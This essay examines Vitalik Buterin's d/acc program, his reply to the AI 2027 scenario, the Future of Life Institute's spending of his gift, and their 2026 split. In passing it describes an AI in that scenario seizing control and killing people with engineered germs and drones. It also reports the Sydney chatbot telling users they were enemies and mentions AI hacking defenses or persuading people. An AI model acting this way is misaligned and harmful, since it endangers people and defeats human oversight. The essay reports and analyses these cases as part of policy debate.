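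The second was a worldwide "soft pause" on industrial computing hardware. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc* (2025) says the pause could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent. A three-month training run would take two and a half years with a tenth of the computing power and 25 years with a hundredth. The proposal fits awkwardly with his objections to central control, because someone would need the power to impose the pause on everyone. Limiting it to industrial hardware would at least keep that power narrow. In 2024 he had spoken favorably of exempting from AI regulation anything that runs on ordinary consumer machines.

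Buterin returned to the dangers of a single controller six months later. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives by 2027. In its darker ending, the United States races to beat China, and an AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the world. The AI covers the land with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen slow-acting germs, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors.

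Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) granted most of the scenario's assumptions about technology but questioned why only one side benefits from the technology. In the scenario, medicine cures cancer and aging by 2029, but a year later people are as vulnerable to germs as they are today. Buterin argued that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories, the second-strongest can install filters and sensors in buildings. People wouldn't need a complete victory, because a high chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI already in a comfortable position.

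For this to work, he thought, local authorities that the leading AI doesn't control must run physical security, and the AI must be unable to hack their defenses or persuade everyone that defense is unnecessary. To resist persuasion, people would use AIs that run on their own devices and are loyal to them. If time was short, he thought it would help to give these AIs to politicians, officials and programmers first.

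Kokotajlo shared the essay on LessWrong the next day under the title *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), and Yudkowsky commented on it. One reader argued that a superintelligence would probably find a better way to kill people than any humans could think of, so blocking germs, hacking and persuasion would not show that people were safe. But Buterin had already written that his arguments were speculative and that even a full defense against an AI's germs would leave people in extreme danger.

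A more serious weakness in his argument is that it depends on the second-strongest AI staying fairly close to the strongest. By his own account, defense becomes unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead. He doubted in 2023 and 2024 that the gap would stay small enough, but in 2025 he treated its size as something people could influence by spreading AI widely and slowing the front-runners. He supported a treaty to regulate the most advanced hardware, with no exemption for the military, which he considered the main source of danger. He defended open models as a way to preserve a balance of power, but did not think that releasing a model openly excused a company for advancing the frontier.

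This led Buterin to reverse the argument for helping one well-meaning laboratory win the race. He thought its victory could make the world less safe, because nobody else could resist the winner's AI if it turned out to be misaligned. He preferred to "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves", and noted that a powerful AI could take over a central surveillance system and use it for attack. In August 2025, according to ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin Warns of the Catastrophic Potential of Superintelligent AI* (2025), he added that humanity was not good enough at aligning global values to ensure that a superintelligent AI would benefit everybody.

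The group behind *AI 2027* has since moved closer to Buterin's view of how soon superintelligence should arrive. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group had called for delaying superintelligence to 2040. Buterin had written a year earlier that superintelligence would be less risky in ten years than in three, and less risky still in thirty.

In 2026 Buterin also objected to treating work on general AI as a single race where the only choice is how fast to go. He proposed that Ethereum concentrate on private ways to use AI, payments between AI programs, AI-assisted checks of code, and markets and voting systems in which people's own AIs help them make decisions. These tools could help many AIs and their owners cooperate without a central company, but would do little to stop one AI from getting far ahead of the others.

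## The Future of Life Institute's use of the gift and Buterin's break with it

Buterin gave FLI meme coins without conditions in 2021, and the institute was deciding how to use them while he was developing d/acc. On 13 March 2026 he publicly distanced himself from FLI, mainly because he thought it had shifted from a broad program against existential risk to politics.

### What happened to the money in 2021 and 2022

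In 2021 FLI announced a $25 million grant program, equal to about 4 percent of the $665.9 million value it had recorded for Buterin's gift. It also set up fellowships in his name for young AI safety researchers. FLI's published accounts don't list the fellowships separately, so their share of the money is unknown.

FLI gave away $13.37 million that year, according to the filing that Intellispect republishes. Kindora, a database of grant-makers, lists three grants that add up to this sum, though it dates them to 2024. The largest was $10 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation for charitable work in support of FLI's mission. That foundation manages donor-advised funds, accounts whose donors recommend later which charities get the money. The Improve the News Foundation received $3.25 million for "improved truth-finding tools", and The Future Society received $120,000 for advocacy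 on the European Union's AI Act.

Most of the money left FLI in 2022. FLI's *Statements of Financial Position* show grants of $372.7 million that year and a fall in net assets from $537.1 million to $11.6 million. FLI gave $162.6 million to establish the Lightcone Foundation, a grant-maker in Nevada. Grantable's *Lightcone Foundation* names Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Mihaela Chita-Tegmark and Tallinn as its leaders in 2022, and all four also sat on FLI's board. FLI gave $25,025,000 to another related body, the Future of Life Foundation, whose 2022 income appears in Cause IQ's *Future of Life Foundation*. This grant was separate from the 2021 grants program, which involved a similar amount.

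FLI also lost $150.8 million on its investments in 2022. Its tax filing shows a loss of $90 million because it counts only assets that FLI sold, while the accounts also include falls in the value of assets it still held. Together with the losses of 2021, this reduced Buterin's gift from $665.9 million to roughly $390 million. His figure of $500 million may still be right, since FLI could have sold the coins for that amount and then lost the difference on whatever it bought with the proceeds.

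Including a little income from other sources, FLI had $406.7 million to use in the two years after these losses.

| Use in 2021 and 2022 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Foundation | $162.6 million | 40% |
| Future of Life Foundation | $25.0 million | 6% |
| Other grants in 2022 | $185.1 million | 46% |
| Grants in 2021 | $13.4 million | 3% |
| FLI's own programs and administration | $9.0 million | 2% |
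| Still held by FLI at the end of 2022 | $11.6 million | 3% |

It is unclear who received most of the $185.1 million. The other grants on Kindora's multi-year list total only $19.5 million, so at least $165 million went to recipients not on the list. FLI's ordinary grants rarely exceed a few million dollars. A transfer to a donor-advised fund would explain such a large sum, but the published lists don't confirm one.

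### How FLI pays for its work

Lightcone has since been giving money back to FLI. Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation* lists grants to FLI of $4.25 million and $21.05 million, which match the gifts of investments that FLI recorded in 2023 and 2024. FLI's audited *Financial Statements* report another $45.2 million from Lightcone in 2025. Over the three years, Lightcone supplied 99 percent of the contributions FLI received. Because nearly all of FLI's wealth came from Buterin when it established Lightcone, his gift still funds almost everything FLI does.

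The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* says that part of the gift serves as an endowment, which a charity normally tries to preserve while spending the returns. FLI may be spending more than that. Kindora's figures suggest that Lightcone had about $174 million at the end of 2024. If it gave FLI as much each year as it did in 2025 and earned nothing on its investments, the money would run out in less than four years, even without other grants.

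Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements* for 2023 and 2024 and the later audit show how FLI's spending has grown.

| Spending | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants to charities | $9.2 million (56%) | $7.3 million (42%) | $26.7 million (58%) |
| Pay | $2.6 million (16%) | $3.6 million (20%) | $5.0 million (11%) |
| Marketing and communications | $1.0 million (6%) | $1.9 million (11%) | $5.8 million (13%) |
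| Legal and professional services | $1.9 million (12%) | $2.0 million (12%) | $4.4 million (9%) |
| Everything else | $1.7 million (10%) | $2.7 million (15%) | $4.3 million (9%) |
| Total | $16.3 million | $17.4 million | $46.2 million |

FLI's spending on marketing and communications grew sixfold in two years, while its total spending almost tripled. The accounts have no separate line for policy work or lobbying. They include policy staff's pay with everyone else's, and some of the grants fund advocacy by other groups. In 2025 FLI spent $17.6 million, or 38 percent of its budget, on programs other than grants. Its own policy work and public campaigns cannot have cost much more than that, and probably cost less, because the figure also covers its other projects.

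### Press scrutiny

The gift attracted wide attention in March 2024, when Politico published Brendan Bordelon's *The little-known AI group that got $660 million*. Bordelon described FLI as a young nonprofit with about two dozen employees in the United States and Europe that was pressing for strict rules on AI. He presented the donation as a sign of the growing financial power of groups concerned with AI. According to the subtitle, FLI was building a network "to fixate governments on the AI apocalypse".

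By then FLI no longer had anything like $660 million. The losses had taken about two-fifths of that sum, and FLI's own net assets at the end of 2023 were only $1.2 million, though Lightcone, run by much the same people, held far more. Politico's underlying concern was also reasonable, since a group trying to influence several governments depended almost entirely on one man's gift.

FLI answers that concern by saying that Buterin, its "largest donor by far", has no formal or informal role in its decisions. It takes no money from governments, large technology companies or companies trying to build general AI, and names Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI among those it would refuse. Tallinn, however, is both a past donor and a director. In an earlier version of the page, FLI made him an exception to its rule that donors don't influence its positions. In the current version, it says he takes part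 as one of five directors, under the same conflict-of-interest policy as the others.

FLI's funding came up again in 2026, in a dispute about money in AI politics. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a New York Post article on a Bull Moose Project report. The report claimed that a network of donors around Dustin Moskovitz had given over $611 million to candidates, political groups and AI safety organizations, including FLI. Pixel Envy called the coverage deceptive. FLI's accounts suggest that the network can't have given it much in recent years, because apart from Lightcone's money, FLI received only about $770,000 in contributions from 2022 to 2025.

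### Buterin's statement of March 2026

Buterin was responding to people who held him responsible for FLI's politics. In a post on X, whose opening appears in EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation*, he complained of frequent posts that mentioned his donation and connected him to FLI's "various policy actions".

Buterin recalled the broad plan on existential risk, peace and truth-finding that had won him over in 2021, and said FLI had since prioritized cultural and political action. Before writing the post, he had told FLI several times that he disagreed, according to MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s AI Strategy* (2026).

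Buterin objected more broadly to "large-scale coordinated political action with big money pools". He thought it could easily provoke a backlash and solve problems in a way that was "both authoritarian and fragile", even if nobody intended that. For example, a campaign for safety rules might end up exempting national security agencies, which Buterin considered a major source of the danger, citing leaks from government laboratories as an example. Such an exemption would control the public while allowing some of the most dangerous work to continue.

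He also objected to FLI's approach to biological risk. He said FLI mainly wanted AI models and the machines that synthesize biological material to refuse dangerous requests. Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?* quotes him calling this "a very fragile solution", because people can get around the restrictions.

Buterin feared that when the restrictions failed, campaigners might call for a ban on open-source AI, because anyone can download an open model and remove its restrictions. They might then support one "good-guy AI company" and try to stop everyone else from reaching its level. That would bring back the single controller he had rejected in 2023. He added that such plans "make the rest of the world your enemy".

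This is a forecast, and any of its steps could fail to happen. A restriction that some people can evade may still stop many others, and a government could require one without banning open models. Buterin acknowledged part of this when he warned against "putting all your eggs into this strategy". The last step also contradicts FLI's stated position, since the institute refuses money from the companies that might become dominant. But Buterin's argument was about unintended results, so FLI's good intentions only partly answer it.

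Buterin was particularly worried about Anthropic that month. In MEXC's *Can ‘AI safety’ be used as a global dominance tool?* (2026), he questioned why the company should decide which safeguards its open-source competitors need. He feared that people would no longer be able to distinguish AI safety from the belief that "our company/our country deserves to run the world".

Buterin still approved of some of FLI's work. He praised its recent declaration in favor of "pro-human" AI, which united conservatives, progressives, libertarians and religious leaders around keeping humans in charge, and welcomed its research on how to prevent AI from concentrating power. He wished the institute well and asked it to be careful. The break was a public disagreement about methods. He had no continuing donation to withdraw and did not ask for the money back.

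### FLI's case for politics

FLI had given Buterin two reasons for its change of emphasis, according to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety*. It believed that general AI was much closer than it had been in 2021, and that somebody had to counter the money large AI companies were spending on lobbying. If FLI stayed out of politics, legislators would hear mostly from those companies.

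Buterin's own proposals make this hard for him to dismiss. In 2025 he had supported legal liability for harm from AI, a possible worldwide pause on industrial computing hardware, and a treaty covering the most advanced chips. All three require governments to act, and governments seldom restrain a profitable industry without pressure. He could consistently want such laws while fearing a large, centrally directed campaign for them, but he would then need another way to get them passed, and the published accounts of his post don't describe one.

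Aguirre, FLI's executive director, replied by stressing what the two sides had in common. Both support secure chips, formal verification and compute governance (rules about who may use large amounts of computing power and for what). Buterin was already funding some of this. He had recently set aside about $40 million for defensive technology, slightly less than FLI spent in 2025. Much of it was for secure hardware, and the rest was for air filters, early detection of pandemics and software that can be checked for safety.

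FLI and Buterin may agree only narrowly on chips, since they could fund the same engineering and still disagree about who should have the final say over the finished chip. With a tamper-proof chip, the owner could be sure that no government or company is spying on it. The same technology could also enforce a limit that a government has set and the owner can't remove. Buterin emphasizes the first use and wants the designs to be open source, so that no single body controls them. Compute governance often needs something closer to the second use, as would the hardware pause he discussed in 2025.

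FLI and Buterin differ more clearly on biological risk. By Buterin's account, FLI concentrates on stopping people from making a dangerous germ, while he would rather make any germ spread less easily. Air filters work even if a restriction on a machine fails, and nobody has to decide who can be trusted with the machine. But fitting them in enough buildings would take years, and they would reduce the damage from an engineered plague without preventing its release. A government worried about the near future would have good reason to fund both approaches.

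### Whether anyone changed

FLI was already trying to influence governments and the public when Buterin chose it, as anyone who looked into it in 2021 could have learned. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Future of Life Institute* lists the bills on which FLI lobbied the US Congress, including a spending act that passed in December 2020, five months before he gave away his coins. In 2021 FLI paid its director of US and international policy $124,136, almost as much as the $129,158 it reported in wages for all staff below executive level, according to its filing on ProPublica. Longterm Wiki records that FLI had also campaigned against autonomous weapons at the United Nations and produced *Slaughterbots*, a popular series of videos about them.

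The institute then did so on a much larger scale. In 2023 its open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments gathered more than 33,000 signatures. Over the next two years its communications budget grew faster than the rest of its spending, so Buterin was right that the emphasis had moved.

However, FLI did not abandon the rest of the plan it had shown him. Grants to other charities were still its largest expense in 2025. FLI and Lightcone have together given the Improve the News Foundation at least $16.3 million, which fits the promise to help people find out what is true. FLI also gave $619,861 for university research on the consequences of nuclear war, and more through another grant. It seems to have done the least on biology. Kindora's list includes money for conserving biodiversity but no grant for defense against pandemics, though the 2022 grants missing from the list could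 include such work.

Buterin's views changed less. He had distrusted concentrated power since at least 2014, and in complaining about national security agencies he repeated his July 2025 demand that a hardware treaty cover the military. Between 2023 and 2025 he had become more willing to slow AI down, which brought him closer to FLI's aims, but he still did not trust a rich organization to pursue them through politics.

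The disagreement probably arose mainly from the size of the gift. FLI spent $468,809 in all of 2020, too little to fund lobbying that could threaten anyone's freedom. Buterin remembers expecting the coins to raise $10 million to $25 million, and even $25 million would have covered only about six months of FLI's spending at its 2025 rate. Instead, the coins raised enough to create the kind of big money pool he objected to.

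## How far the earlier contact explains the 2023 program

Buterin's 2023 program took its account of AI danger largely from people he had been reading since about 2013. His refusal to put one body in charge began before then, and other experiences strengthened it. He similarly agreed with FLI that the danger was serious, but they fell out in 2026 over how to deal with it.

### Five features of the program

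The table has three questions about each feature, and the answers about the time before the contact are the least certain. Buterin was nineteen when he read Yudkowsky's novel in October 2013, and most of what he had published by then was journalism about Bitcoin.

| Feature | Did he hold it before the contact? | Is it in his work before 2023? | Whom or what does he credit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern about takeover | No sign of it | Yes, in 2016 and 2019 | "AI risk people", Yudkowsky |
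| Differential development | No sign of it | Similar reasoning in 2019, without the name | Effective altruists |
| Distrust of a single controller | Probably | Yes, from 2014 | His Russian origin, the rationalists and recent politics |
| Built-in delay | No sign of it | Yes, from 2016 | The DAO's waiting periods |
| Human-AI merging | No, though he supported life extension | Not in his 2016 essay or 2019 interview | An idea he had "heard about more recently" |

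The evidence that the earlier contact influenced Buterin is strongest for his fear of AI takeover. In a 2019 interview with Robert Wiblin, published by Wiblin and Harris, he called takeover the "101 risk that the AI risk people yell at you about". In his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he called AI killing everyone a "Yudkowskian" concern. The libertarian books he read as a teenager don't argue that AI could take over, but he was making that argument by 2016, long before most of his industry took an interest.

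Buterin seems to have learned the value of delay from protecting money. In 2019 he was recommending a savings wallet that waits a day before it pays out. The owner names several friends in advance, and if a thief gets the owner's key, a majority of the friends can replace it before the money leaves. His 2016 essay had suggested that AI researchers might borrow the idea of delay from blockchains, so on this point he was trying to influence them.

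In the 2023 essay, Buterin only tentatively suggested slowing AI. He asked whether people might prefer an outright ban on the most advanced research to a licensing system that left it to a few companies. Under this proposal, developers would have to publish the models that remained legal, which would reduce the profit motive and give everyone access. His earlier contact with AI-risk thinking had given him the reason to fear AI that he needed before he would consider such a proposal.

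The early contact explains merging with AI less than it explains any other part of the 2023 program. The essay mentions a proposal called the Open Agency Architecture, which would split an AI's planning, acting and interpreting into separate parts with human feedback between them. Buterin had also learned from using AI tools himself. He bought a laptop with a graphics chip to run AI models at home and used a model to draw some of his blog's pictures. He found that getting a particular picture, rather than just an impressive one, could take 20 rounds of erasing parts and asking the program to redraw them. That made it easier to imagine people and machines continuing to work together.

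The more distant steps, such as uploading minds, were familiar to readers of Hanson, whose book *The Age of Em* imagines an economy of uploaded people. Buterin discussed the book with Wiblin in 2024 but did not say when he had read it.

### What the essay tells effective altruists

Near the end of *My techno-optimism*, Buterin lists eight groups and tells each why d/acc should appeal to it. He tells effective altruists that d/acc is "a re-branding of the effective-altruist idea of differential technology development", with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values. In the same list, he calls d/acc a subspecies of effective accelerationism, of techno-libertarianism and of solarpunk, a movement that imagines a green future built by local communities. Because he tailors each description to its audience, the "re-branding" line is weaker evidence that he borrowed the idea than it looks on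 its own. In his 2025 sequel, Buterin cited this sort of coalition-building as a sign that d/acc was working.

A passage in the middle of the essay is better evidence, because he isn't trying to win over any particular group there. He says the core idea "has roots in effective altruist literature under a different name" and recommends a 2022 account of it by researchers at Oxford. He doesn't say when he first came across the idea. It may have been by 2021, when, by his later account, he "fully identified as EA", or as late as 2022.

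Buterin could have borrowed the idea of differential development without rejecting a central authority. Bostrom, who proposed the idea in 2002, still argued in 2019 that only stronger policing and global governance would offer general protection. Buterin added the requirement that defenses should not give more power to a central body, and he supported it with writers from outside the AI debate, including James C. Scott and the historian Sarah Paine. Scott described highland peoples in Southeast Asia who used the mountains to stay beyond the reach of states. Paine contrasts sea powers, protected by water and enriched by trade, with land powers that must conquer their neighbors or be conquered.

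Buterin also drew on a funding experiment in which people disliked being able to vote money away from projects. These sources have little to do with superintelligence, but they support the part of the program that differs most clearly from Bostrom's.

### Ethereum's commitment to decentralization

Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, also described d/acc as a "rebranding", but of the Ethereum community's left-wing libertarianism. Buterin's article of 10 January 2014, the month he first presented Ethereum, is good evidence for this. The article, reprinted in *Proof of Stake*, compares markets with institutions as ways of getting people to do useful work. A central institution can pay for something that helps a million people slightly, which a market usually won't do because nobody gains enough to pay for it. But Buterin wrote that "centralization has risks of its own", and he hoped that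 new currencies would offer a third way.

In 2023 Buterin was still looking for a way to meet a need everyone shares without putting a central body in charge. The need was now protection from catastrophe, and he proposed to meet it with defensive technology.

Schneider's introduction and notes to the same book show that Buterin had to defend this preference within his own project. Older, more experienced collaborators wanted Ethereum to be a for-profit company, but he insisted on a nonprofit foundation. He still became what Schneider calls a "benevolent dictator", because users trusted him more than anyone else. He therefore knew from experience that power can gather around one person even in a system designed to prevent it, which is a practical reason to doubt that a world AI authority would stay within its limits.

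Buterin's work on Ethereum explains much less about why he feared AI itself. In 2019 he told Wiblin that only a "small pocket" of the cryptocurrency community cared about the long-term future, and named his friend Jeff Coleman as the other person in Ethereum who actively promoted the subject. If building decentralized networks led people to worry about extinction, more of the community should have shared that concern.

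By 2024 Buterin reported that many people in cryptocurrency feared AI because they saw it as a technology of centralization and cryptocurrency as its opposite, a contrast he associated with Thiel. Some wanted to develop cryptocurrency faster so that it could keep up. They were worried about what governments and companies would do with AI, which does not require believing that an AI could escape everyone's control. Buterin thought there was "really something" to the contrast, but he had accepted both fears.

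### Russia and the war in Ukraine

In the 2024 interview, Wiblin tried to explain why he trusted authorities more than many of his listeners did. He pointed to growing up in Australia in the 1990s and 2000s, with kind parents, a pleasant school and a government that made mistakes but didn't seem malevolent. Buterin said his own answer was "I am from Mother Russia."

Buterin left Russia at six, so he can't have had much direct experience of its government as a child. His family may have passed on some distrust, but the reasons he gave concerned recent events. He said that Vladimir Putin had spent two decades dismantling organized opposition, and had begun using facial recognition against protesters only in the last five or ten years. He also believed that Russian forces had used similar methods in the parts of Ukraine they occupied in March 2022, and had tortured some of the demonstrators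 they identified.

These events came too late to explain what he told Harper's about power in 2014, but they help explain why he wrote so much in the 2023 essay about dictators with AI, a subject missing from his 2016 essay. In one passage he describes the danger of an AI that does exactly what it is told: a ruler gets drunk at ten in the evening, becomes angry about insults on Twitter at eleven, and has a robot army across the border by midnight.

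The war also gave Buterin examples of useful defenses. The satellite network Starlink kept Ukraine online when it could not rely on ordinary infrastructure. He said that Ukraine, with hardly any navy, had cheaply destroyed a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. But he was wary of concluding that the world should simply arm the right side. In his view, people who welcomed American military technology because it helped Ukraine were assuming that America would remain dominant and good. In the interview he cited Gaza as a reminder of how quickly the next war can look different. His doubts about entrusting AI to a well-meaning country therefore came from current events as well as political theory.

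### COVID-19 and Balvi

Buterin described his move into biological defense as "a bit of an accident", because meme coins paid for it. Some of CryptoRelief's money went to Balvi, his fund for work against COVID-19 and other airborne diseases.

Balvi requires the projects it supports to be open source, so that anyone can copy the results. It has paid for air filters and monitors in several countries, cheap tests, more comfortable masks, vaccines, research on a type of ultraviolet light that can disinfect the air in occupied rooms, and a system that searches public data for early signs of an outbreak. Its model was the nineteenth-century engineers who defeated cholera by cleaning up the water supply. Buterin wanted buildings to similarly protect people from airborne germs. He also hoped that within a month of a new outbreak, people everywhere could get a locally made vaccine and take it themselves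 as a nasal spray. Governments would then have much less reason to impose mandates.

Buterin's work with the Balvi fund is an important alternative to AI risk as an explanation for the 2023 program. It gave him two years of practice in reducing a danger without controlling the people exposed to it, and biology is the area of d/acc where he had the most work to show. He learned much of the detail from the fund's work, and he thanks its volunteers in the essay for their comments.

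But Buterin's basic approach predated COVID-19. In 2019, he suggested leaving the cities as an alternative to a world government that policed homemade germs. His work on disease also had some connection to effective altruism. He remembered that 80,000 Hours had interviewed the biosecurity expert Andy Weber about making bioweapons obsolete, an episode that covered many of the same defenses. Balvi seems to have given him better ideas than leaving the cities, which was rather impractical, and made him more confident that defense could work.

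### Why he published it in November 2023

Two recent developments explain the timing. Early in 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, began telling users things like "You are an enemy of mine and of Bing." Buterin thought the episode had made many people realize that AI could be frightening. He also thought it reasonable to say that in 2022 or 2023 AI had passed the Turing test, which checks whether a machine can pass for human in conversation. He expected historians to date the start of roughly human-level AI to those years. In 2019 he could discuss superintelligence as a distant possibility, but by 2023 it was a practical question for his industry.

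Buterin then wrote his essay partly in answer to Andreessen's manifesto and adapted its title. Andreessen had celebrated a "techno-capital machine" that carries humanity forward. Buterin answered that solar power had become cheap because people had deliberately worked on it for decades. Without the manifesto, he might have written a different essay or waited longer to write one.

The manifesto and the chatbots do not explain his conclusion, though, because everyone in the technology industry could see them and many people decided that AI should advance as fast as possible.

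### Others with similar ties

Several other people had connections to both cryptocurrency and AI risk, but they used their money and influence differently.

- **Jaan Tallinn** is a longtime MIRI donor and sits on the board of FLI, which campaigns for governments to restrict AI.
- **Jed McCaleb** made a large gift of Ripple's currency to MIRI in 2013. The gift suggests that he took the problem seriously, but not whether he wanted one careful project to take the lead or many projects to balance one another.
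- **Sam Bankman-Fried**, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, paid for work on AI risk through his foundation and gave heavily to politicians. A New York jury convicted him of fraud in November 2023. Buterin said that Bankman-Fried had tried to change the political system in a "unilateral and awful way", apparently breaking many rules as he did so.

Tallinn is the most useful comparison because he commented on drafts of Buterin's 2016 and 2023 essays, yet he helps direct an institute whose political methods Buterin rejects. The two men seem to have become interested in AI risk and blockchains in opposite orders. Tallinn was a major MIRI donor by 2014, and Buterin noticed his interest in blockchains two years later. Buterin was writing about Bitcoin before he is known to have read anything on AI risk.

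The sample exaggerates how well exposure to AI-risk thinking predicts donations, because McCaleb and Bankman-Fried were included partly for funding AI-risk work. People in cryptocurrency who read Yudkowsky and lost interest made no donations that would identify them, so these three cases can't show how often reading him persuades anyone. They do show that people with ties to both cryptocurrency and AI-risk thinking can disagree about how much power to concentrate.

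Comparing Buterin with Wiblin is a better test of where Buterin's distrust came from. Wiblin had no career in cryptocurrency, but he knew effective altruism and the AI-risk arguments very well and, like Buterin, put the chance of catastrophe near 10 percent. But he was more willing than Buterin to accept centralized control as the lesser evil, and he suspected that trust in authority was the hidden cause of many disagreements about AI. It is hard to explain the difference between the two men by what they had read about AI. The difference fits what each said about his background, though two people are far too few to separate upbringing from temperament.

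Buterin's temperament may have mattered a good deal. He once distinguished "concave" from "convex" dispositions and described himself as concave, meaning that he usually prefers a mixture to an all-or-nothing choice. For example, if the good a donation does grows with the square root of its size, giving $50 to each of two causes does about 14 units of good, while giving $100 to one does 10. Buterin applied this preference to his diet as well as his giving, cutting down on sugar and eating more vegetables without fully adopting any one diet. Someone with this disposition might be expected to accept the AI-risk movement's warning without adopting its boldest plan.

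Buterin's contact with AI-risk groups could also have led him to reject that plan. Critch had worked at MIRI and still argued against letting any one group carry out a pivotal act, so people could reach that view without having built a blockchain.

### Whether he would have reached it anyway

The best evidence that the contact mattered concerns the refusal. In 2024 Buterin credited the "Scott Alexander / Yudkowskian mindset" with teaching him not to act as though he were certainly right. His rule was "Act in ways that you would find acceptable if the opposite team were acting." He used it to criticize Bankman-Fried, and he thought OpenAI's board had probably failed the same test. He also used it against AI safety people who feel entitled to "break the glass" in an emergency. A laboratory planning to disable its rivals' computers would hardly accept the same plan from them. If his memory is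 right, he learned from the rationalists both about the danger and one of his main arguments against their remedy.

He said this just after Bankman-Fried's fraud and the turmoil at OpenAI, when anyone sympathetic to effective altruism had a reason to stress its more cautious teachings. But in 2017, well before either event, he had quoted Alexander's advice about dividing power, so he did not invent the influence afterwards. It probably gave him a clearer argument for a distrust he already had.

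The best argument against crediting the earlier contact is that by 2023 Buterin no longer needed it. Chatbots had made AI risk front-page news, and he had spent a decade building networks without a central authority. He was also learning what defenses could do from Balvi and what a government could do with surveillance from events in Russia. Somebody with that experience who first heard of AI takeover in 2023 could have combined the same ideas within months.

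This argument explains his rejection of a single controller well, since he would very probably have reached that view without MIRI or the rationalists, but it explains his fear of AI takeover less well. Many people in cryptocurrency had the same experience of decentralized networks and saw the same chatbots, but concluded only that governments and big companies would misuse AI. Buterin had given money to study AI takeover in 2017, when doing so brought him little attention and his industry was mostly indifferent. Without the earlier contact, he might well have published a defense of decentralized technology in 2023 that treated AI mainly as a tool for dictators.
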